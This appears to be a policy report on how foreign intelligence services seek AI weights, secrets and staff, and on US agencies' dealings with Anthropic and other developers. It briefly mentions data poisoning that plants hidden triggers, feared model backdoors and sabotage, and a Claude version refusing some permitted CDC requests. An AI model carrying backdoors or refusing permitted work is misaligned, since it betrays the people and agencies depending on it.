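# Foreign intelligence services and AI: how talent, technology and model capabilities move between states

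## What governments seek from AI developers

Foreign intelligence services try to obtain technology and know-how from AI companies, and those companies' home governments try to stop them. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). On 23 April, the White House accused foreign groups, most of them in China, of copying American AI models on a huge scale, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department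 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission in April that China had few reasons to steal AI until the leading models recently became useful for hacking (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). In 2025 an AI system from the company XBow found more software flaws than any human on a leaderboard that ranks such finds. Anthropic's Mythos gave states a further motive for theft, because it was not available to the public at the time and they had no lawful way to test what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly found flaws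 in other people's software, which a hacking service would value for their own sake.

China's motives are mixed, however. Its internet filter blocks American AI services, and in April the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. Lohn attributes this partly to fear that a foreign supplier could cut China off in a crisis, and partly to fear of hidden triggers in foreign models. Researchers have planted such triggers with as few as 250 doctored documents. On this account, Beijing cares less about having the best model than about building its own industry and reducing American dominance of world markets. It may therefore still want very much to learn how foreign products are made, even when it refuses to buy them.

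### Five things that can change hands

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in her 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for one of today's leading models probably takes up several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out of a company's network. A thief who gets the file gains the model's abilities, and can modify the model at will, without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

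Running the model still takes hardware. The Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a three-terabyte file would need at least 22 of them just to hold it. An intelligence unit with a narrow purpose could probably obtain that many, but a country that wanted to use the model across its industry would need vastly more. The file also becomes outdated, because it contains one finished model and not the methods or data that its developers will use for the next.

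Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ways to train or run models better or more cheaply. They include a model's design, the sequence of steps in its training and research ideas unknown outside the developer. Toner points out that such a secret may be a single sentence, which someone can send in a chat message or memorize. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information of this sort. Whoever obtains such a secret still has no model to run and must train one, which requires chips, data and staff. A technique that halves the cost of training is therefore very valuable to a developer that already trains large models, but nearly worthless to a country without one.

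AI developers need chips both to train models and to run them. They can own the chips or rent time on another company's machines over the internet, in which case no hardware crosses a border. They also need methods, data and engineers. Chinese developers have all of these, which helps explain why, by Lohn's account, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips that fall under US export controls. Rented time is easier to get than smuggled chips, but it is also easier to lose because the owner of the machines can cut the customer off. Toner considers stolen chip designs of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

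Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents do not fully record. Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. These machines are difficult to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. The equivalent in AI is a sense of why a training run has gone wrong and which fix to try first. A country acquires this knowledge by hiring people or sending its own people to learn, but one recruit brings only part of what a team knows and needs chips and colleagues to be of much use. Lohn expects some of this protection against theft to weaken as companies write down their working habits for AI agents to follow, which puts more of their engineers' knowledge in files that a hacker can copy.

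A foreign intelligence service can use a model without stealing it by opening an account, under a false name if necessary. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that in November 2026 Google described Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI platforms to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Lohn cites a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models against real victims in a chain of about twenty, each with its own job. The techniques were old, but the AI could try a great many of them. The user needs little beyond an account and some skill, but depends on a provider that can monitor the traffic and close the account. A service with its own computers can avoid this dependence by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if it can accept a somewhat weaker model.

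A model's user ordinarily keeps only its answers, but those answers can be used to train another model. This is called distillation, and it gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Toner told the senators that a rival cannot steal a whole model this way. The rival can shorten or skip some stages of building its own, but it still needs a model to train, the computing power to train it and people who know how.

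### Direction, toleration and rivalry

When technology leaves a company for another country, that country's government may have directed the transfer, tolerated it or had no part in it. A government directs a transfer when an official body tasks, pays or controls whoever takes the technology. It tolerates a transfer when officials know about it, or prefer not to know, and do nothing. The government has no part in ordinary commercial rivalry, in which a company copies a competitor or poaches its staff to benefit its own products.

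Different evidence points to state direction, state toleration and commercial rivalry. Direction leaves traces such as instructions from an intelligence officer, payments from a state body, or servers that a known service has used in earlier operations. Toleration is harder to prove because the evidence is mostly inaction, such as when one government hands over names and the other arrests nobody. Rivalry is the simplest explanation when the trail ends at a company that put the material into its own product and the evidence shows no official involvement. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That wording covers direction and at least some toleration. Lohn remembers optimism about the agreement but hears much less optimism today.

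Accusers often don't specify in public which of these they mean. In the April memo Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote of foreign entities "principally based in China", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Axios described the accused as "China-backed actors". Being based in China does not show that a company has the Chinese state's backing, and the three firms that Anthropic has named, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, have an obvious commercial reason to copy a stronger competitor. The American developers treated the copying as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

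Security companies hedge in a similar way. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint attributed a campaign to a "China-aligned" group that posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. "Aligned" commonly means that a group's targets and tools fit a state's interests, but it leaves open who gave the orders.

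Even a US conviction for economic espionage may not establish that a foreign government sought the stolen secrets. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, but not that the government asked for it. The separate offence of stealing trade secrets covers a thief who acts for a rival company or for personal gain.

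US officials believe that an executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed is a Chinese intelligence asset, meaning someone who supplies an intelligence service with information or access, whether or not the service employs them. In November three committee chairmen in the House of Representatives called her a "publicly reported" asset, referring to press coverage. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". In a separate case, prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and according to IANS, prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any foreign government.

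### Spies, spy-catchers, prosecutors and licensing officers

Governments deal with these issues through several kinds of work that press reports tend to conflate. One is foreign intelligence collection, which means gathering other countries' secrets for one's own government. It usually breaks the law of the country where it takes place, and its results normally stay classified.

Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying by foreign services. Its officers may warn a company, expel a diplomat or leave a spy in place to learn who else is involved, so a success may never lead to a court case. For fiscal 2025, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreigners tried to obtain sensitive technology or information held by cleared industry, according to IANS, compared with more than 2,700 in its previous report. Cleared industry means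 firms and universities whose staff hold security clearances, meaning the government has investigated them and approved their access to classified information. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to a little over 22,000. Analysts identify the incidents from such reports. The incidents are attempts, so the count does not measure how much was stolen, and the share involving AI firms is unknown.

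A criminal investigation aims to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular offence. In the United States, the FBI handles both criminal investigations and counterintelligence, and the two can conflict because a trial may expose the source that led investigators to the suspect.

Export controls can restrict a person's access to technology even when nobody suspects that person of wrongdoing. The US Commerce Department decides which goods and technology need an export licence, and its rules also apply inside the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person, broadly, is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. The department can also send a company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that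 the company needs a licence for named exports. Such a letter can bar an employee from access to a model. The June order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, and the department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

### Which states collect

Public reporting names China most often. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). A New York Times investigation in December, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, also named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Iran and North Korea are reported more often to use models than to steal them. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that hacking groups tied to Iran, North Korea, Russia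 and China had used OpenAI's services. Nearly all of this information comes from American officials, companies and newspapers, so it covers spying on American developers far better than spying by the United States and its allies.

American policy openly calls for spying on foreign AI. Section 4(e) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the whole "AI technology stack". The memorandum defines that stack to include chips, servers and cloud services, data pipelines, models, the security measures that protect models, and applications. The order also extends to foreign AI policies. Its scope is much wider than weapons, covering whatever threatens US national security, economic security or "strategic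 competitiveness". The Secretary of State is to draw up a plan for sharing findings with allies where appropriate.

The new memorandum sets a priority without describing methods, and much of such collection may consist of reading Chinese papers and testing Chinese models that anyone can download. The memorandum does not address whether agencies may pass foreign secrets to American companies. President Obama ruled out collecting trade secrets for that purpose in a 2014 directive. British and French law could allow similar work. Since 1994, British law has allowed the foreign intelligence service, MI6, to act in the interests of Britain's economic well-being, and French law lists major economic, industrial and scientific interests among the grounds for surveillance.

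NSPM-11 uses the term "artificial intelligence", but newer American documents often use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass the best human minds in almost every field. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term US law's existing definition of AI, so it covers everything from simple prediction programs upwards. Statutes keep the old term, California has told its agencies to do the same, and some federal web pages use both. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals, therefore deals with AI that already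 exists.

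## How intelligence agencies work with AI companies at home

Intelligence agencies buy AI from companies in their own country, protect those companies from foreign spies, invest in small suppliers, exchange staff with the industry, and sometimes press or compel a company to act. One agency can do several of these things at once. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government systems against hackers, uses commercial models, tests unreleased ones and advises their makers on security. The American record is the most complete, partly because Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March 2026 and a court then published much of the evidence.

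### Customer

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let officials use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

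Those two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once it hands a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see what officials type.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. A month later the president issued NSPM-11, the memorandum that also orders spying on foreign AI, though most of it concerns the agencies' own use of the technology. In section 2(a) the White House tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Section 4(a) gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they can get new models from several vendors quickly. The White House blames earlier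 administrations in the memorandum for letting agencies depend on single suppliers.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This changes little for a model that already runs inside a classified network, out of its developer's reach. It matters more for services that run on the developer's own machines, where the developer could close an account or replace a model overnight.

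Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including those on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires one, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", so a company cannot tell in advance how many refusals would amount to one. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to contractors, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the government to write the memorandum's principles into its contracts.

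In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials read these clauses as an attempt to gain leverage. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the government is a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The government therefore offers contracts and security help, threatens to end the contracts, and brings in rival suppliers so that no single one can dictate terms. In Nguyen's view, the memorandum settles who controls a system in use but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that the United States gains by losing access to one of its leading AI companies. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)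 that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

### Protector

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 orders the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. They are to work through the AI Security Center, which the NSA created in 2023. The government may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks on AI systems, carry out security research that companies cannot do alone, and help protect data centres and vet personnel. The clause sets no penalty for a company that declines.

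The deadline for these partnerships and for the purchasing reforms in section 4(a) was 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to tell the public whether they met it, and part of the policy is in a classified annex. On 8 December the NSA told Axios that it was working with AI companies against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The quoted statement does not name the companies or describe what they receive.

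The NSA also examines models before their release. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an executive order in June set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government and selected private partners early access to "covered frontier models". The NSA decides which models the term covers. The access lasts up to 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. In August the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that usually helps American companies with cyber defence, was "nowhere to be seen" in a White House AI security project.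 Companies that want help are therefore dealing more with intelligence officials, whose work is mostly secret.

A dispute over encryption research shows how government efforts to protect AI companies can also put pressure on them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to the report, the administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused, and also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", but did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA is teaming up with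 AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The denial and the report can both be true if the agency regards a pause in one line of research as a security measure. A company that depends on the government for contracts and warnings may find even a voluntary request hard to refuse.

### Investor and source of staff

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund that the CIA helped to set up in 1999, is the best-known investment arm of American intelligence. It takes small stakes in young companies and usually pays them to adapt a product to the agencies' needs. In 2003 it invested in Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought the next year and turned into Google Earth. It was also an early backer of the data-analysis company Palantir, which announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. In-Q-Tel's stakes have typically been worth a few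 million dollars at most. That is enough to influence a start-up, but not a frontier developer that raises billions, some of it from Gulf state investors. The agencies influence those developers through contracts, regulation and personal ties.

Former officials provide many of those ties. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA when it created the AI Security Center, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA files in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of the public's rights. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, OpenAI also hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in August 2025 to run its corporate security. The article also describes recruits from the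 CIA. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt.

Former officials know how foreign services operate and whom to call in Washington, which is useful to a company that expects to be spied on. Their contacts can also help it win government business. A board member who spent decades in intelligence may be slower to object to an agency's request, but these appointments do not show that an agency directs either company.

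People also move from the companies to the government. In June 2025 the US Army gave reserve commissions to four technology executives, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil and Meta's Andrew Bosworth. In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, the White House calls for a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could draw on.

### How far an American company can refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when the department told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused,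 he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The act lets the president direct private production for national defence.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in letters dated 3 March. It had never before applied that designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

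The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military and intelligence systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had broken the statute by making the designation.

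Much of the reasoning concerned what Anthropic could do to a model already in government hands. In a four-page risk memo, the department warned of hidden "backdoors" and of sabotage in the middle of a military operation. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access to the model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That left the department's claim that it could not trust the company, which the court found hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence, and the day after the designation a senior official emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract. The NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to press reports cited in the ruling.

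Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The majority found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's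 definition of a supply-chain risk.

The two courts applied different laws, but they also differed in how far they deferred to the executive. The California court asked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage, while the appeals court let the secretary act on a judgement about future risk. The appeals court's approach has some merit, because a supplier that cannot alter the current model still decides how to train the next one, and training shapes what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nothing in the record suggests malice and the company worked to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, argues that the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical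 supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The department could have avoided that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, which the California court agreed it was free to do.

In practice, the label restricts much less than Hegseth announced. Government lawyers backed away from the ban on all business with military contractors, and the ban has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in defence work on covered systems, but they can use them elsewhere. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions.

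Both cases may continue. The government was expected to appeal the August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the September decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, an American company can refuse such demands and stay in business, but it may lose its national security customers while the litigation lasts.

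### China's intelligence law and its AI companies

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017, and its legislature amended it slightly in 2018. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law" and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. It also promises state protection for those who help. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, "respect and protect human rights" and uphold the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Under Article 14, intelligence bodies lawfully carrying out their work may ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require".

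Legal scholars disagree about how much this compels. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, argued in 2017 that the law turned a duty to help catch spies into a duty to help with spying. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun disagreed in a 2018 declaration for the telecoms company Huawei. They argued that, under the phrase "in accordance with law" and the protections in Article 8, an agency needs some other legal power before it can demand, for instance, a backdoor in a company's equipment. They added that the duty does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. The Chinese government has also said that it does not ask companies to break foreign law.

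Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the declaration treated the text as though it bound the Communist Party and the security services. If they ignore the law, a company has no independent court to turn to. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks that foreign commentators exaggerate Article 7, which is broad and vague and gives no specific power to seize data. He too concludes that the wording matters little, because officials have many other ways to press a company. They can withhold licences, open investigations or detain executives, and the Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to give the security services technical help. The disagreement over the text therefore matters little to whether a company in China could resist a determined agency. It matters more for foreign operations, where staff and servers may be beyond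 Beijing's reach. Article 7 alone is not proof that any particular company has helped an intelligence service.

The strongest evidence about particular companies concerns their work with the police. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, had supplied police in Xinjiang and Anhui with equipment for collecting voice samples. In October 2019 the US government placed export restrictions on iFlytek, the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and others over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime said it was disappointed and followed the law wherever it operated. Megvii said there were no grounds for the decision. It also said that about 1 per cent of its 2018 revenue came from Xinjiang, and none in the first half of 2019.

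The Chinese military buys AI from a wide range of suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 of its AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 different suppliers. Many were young private companies or universities outside the traditional state defence industry. The notices are firmer evidence than an official's accusation because they record purchases, but they omit whatever the military buys in secret.

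The claims about frontier developers are weaker. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a Beijing developer, saying it had aided China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and its suppliers. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the military can use them without the company's knowledge, and a tender that names DeepSeek shows only that the military wants the model. A contract, a payment or engineers sent to do the work would be evidence of cooperation.

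In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a smaller Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents set out AI tools for influencing opinion and contained profiles of American members of Congress. The researchers said the company had worked with China's intelligence, party and military bodies. GoLaxy denied running a network of fake accounts or building psychological profiles, and said its products used mainly public data.

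### The United Kingdom's testing institute and cyber agency

The British government handles most of its dealings with frontier AI developers through a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The ministry's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. Developers take part voluntarily, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic let it test models before release. The institute publishes many of its results, which intelligence agencies seldom do, but it withholds details that could help an attacker.

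The director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute. GCHQ also runs the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies on how to protect themselves. In November 2023 the centre and its American counterpart published guidelines for building AI systems securely, backed by agencies in 16 other countries. A year later the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together GCHQ, the centre, the institute and universities, with about £8 million in initial public funding.

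The agencies are also customers and investors. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had hired Amazon's cloud business to store classified material. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, set up in 2018, does work similar to In-Q-Tel's. But most of the strongest developers are American, so the British government has less to threaten or offer them than the US government has. The institute's access depends on companies finding its tests useful and wanting good relations with the British government.

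### Compulsion, secrecy and appeal

Only China's law places a general duty on every organisation to assist intelligence work. Anyone who obstructs that work can face up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution in serious cases. American and British agencies have narrower powers of compulsion, mostly over communications and customer records. With a national security letter, the FBI can demand certain customer records without a judge's approval. British ministers can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a telecommunications operator to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. Parliament defined "operator" broadly enough that it might include a chatbot provider, but no public case has tested this. Neither power was designed to make a developer surrender model weights or remove limits on use.

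All three systems impose secrecy. A national security letter can forbid the recipient to mention it, British law generally bars a company from revealing an order, and Article 7 has a similar effect in China, so the public may not learn of a dispute for years. Yahoo fought an American surveillance order and lost in 2008, but its name stayed secret until 2013. Documents released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. When the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, neither side would confirm it. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British customers and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the case's existence secret.

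The clearest difference is in how a company can appeal. American companies can sue in open court, as Anthropic did, although the process is slow and the agency itself may be the first to review its decision. The Defense Department reconsidered its own designation and upheld it in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). The first final judgment came nearly three months later. A British company can ask the minister to review an order or complain to the tribunal, which hears some of its evidence in closed session. Article 27 of China's law lets organisations report intelligence officers who exceed their powers, but the complaint goes to other state bodies. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have challenged an intelligence request in court.

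## Employees and job applicants as a route to secrets

A foreign intelligence service that cannot order an American company to cooperate may still be able to recruit one of the company's employees. An insider has a badge, a login and colleagues who answer questions, so nobody needs to break in. Some insiders take secrets first and look for a backer afterwards, and some applicants lie about their identity to get hired. Few of the known cases involve frontier AI developers, and no American court is known to have found that a foreign government directed an insider working at one.

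### From first contact to discovery

The most detailed public account of a state-run approach to an employee concerns jet engines. Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, looked for specialists at Western aviation companies. In 2017 his associates invited an engineer at GE Aviation to speak at a university in Nanjing, where Xu met him under a false name and paid him $3,500. Requests for technical details came months later, and in early 2018 Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then GE and the FBI knew about the contact, and the engineer was answering under their direction. Belgian police arrested Xu that April when he arrived for a meeting. In 2021 a jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage and related offences, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States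 sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Intelligence services can find such people easily because engineers list their employers and specialities on professional networking sites. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), says that an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. These signs are hard to act on because most of them also occur in ordinary friendships and job hunting.

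Money is a common motive. In the clearest proven case of a state recruiting an employee of a Silicon Valley company, a Saudi official gave Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Abouammo looked up private details of accounts that criticised the kingdom, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors also accuse a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up thousands of accounts, but he left for Saudi Arabia in 2015 and has not stood trial. The Saudis wanted the identities of critics, not technology, but bribing an employee would work equally well for obtaining technical files that the employee can open as part of the job.

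A government can also put pressure on an employee's relatives if they still live within its reach. Chinese officials have done this to people they want to bring home. In a case tried in Brooklyn in 2023, prosecutors said Chinese officials had sent a New Jersey man's elderly father to the United States to urge him to return. According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff. No published American charge is known to allege that a government has used relatives against an AI developer's employee, but employees have good reason not to report such a threat if their parents could suffer for it.

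Reports of romantic approaches rest on weaker evidence. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. IANS reported that a second person confirmed his account, but the conclusion that she was probably a spy is the company's, and nobody has charged her. A member of the security team estimated that suspected cases had nearly doubled in a year. Companies were warning staff about such approaches that year, so some of the increase may come from people reporting encounters they would once have ignored. The best-known allegation of this kind, which China denies, concerns the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang and her relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

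### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he copied material from internal files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged such transfers, but copying the material into Notes first helped him escape immediate detection.

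Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, which covered Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units), its GPU machines, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. None covered model weights. The designs for coordinating GPUs could help any company that already owned many of them, but using the chip designs would require an advanced factory.

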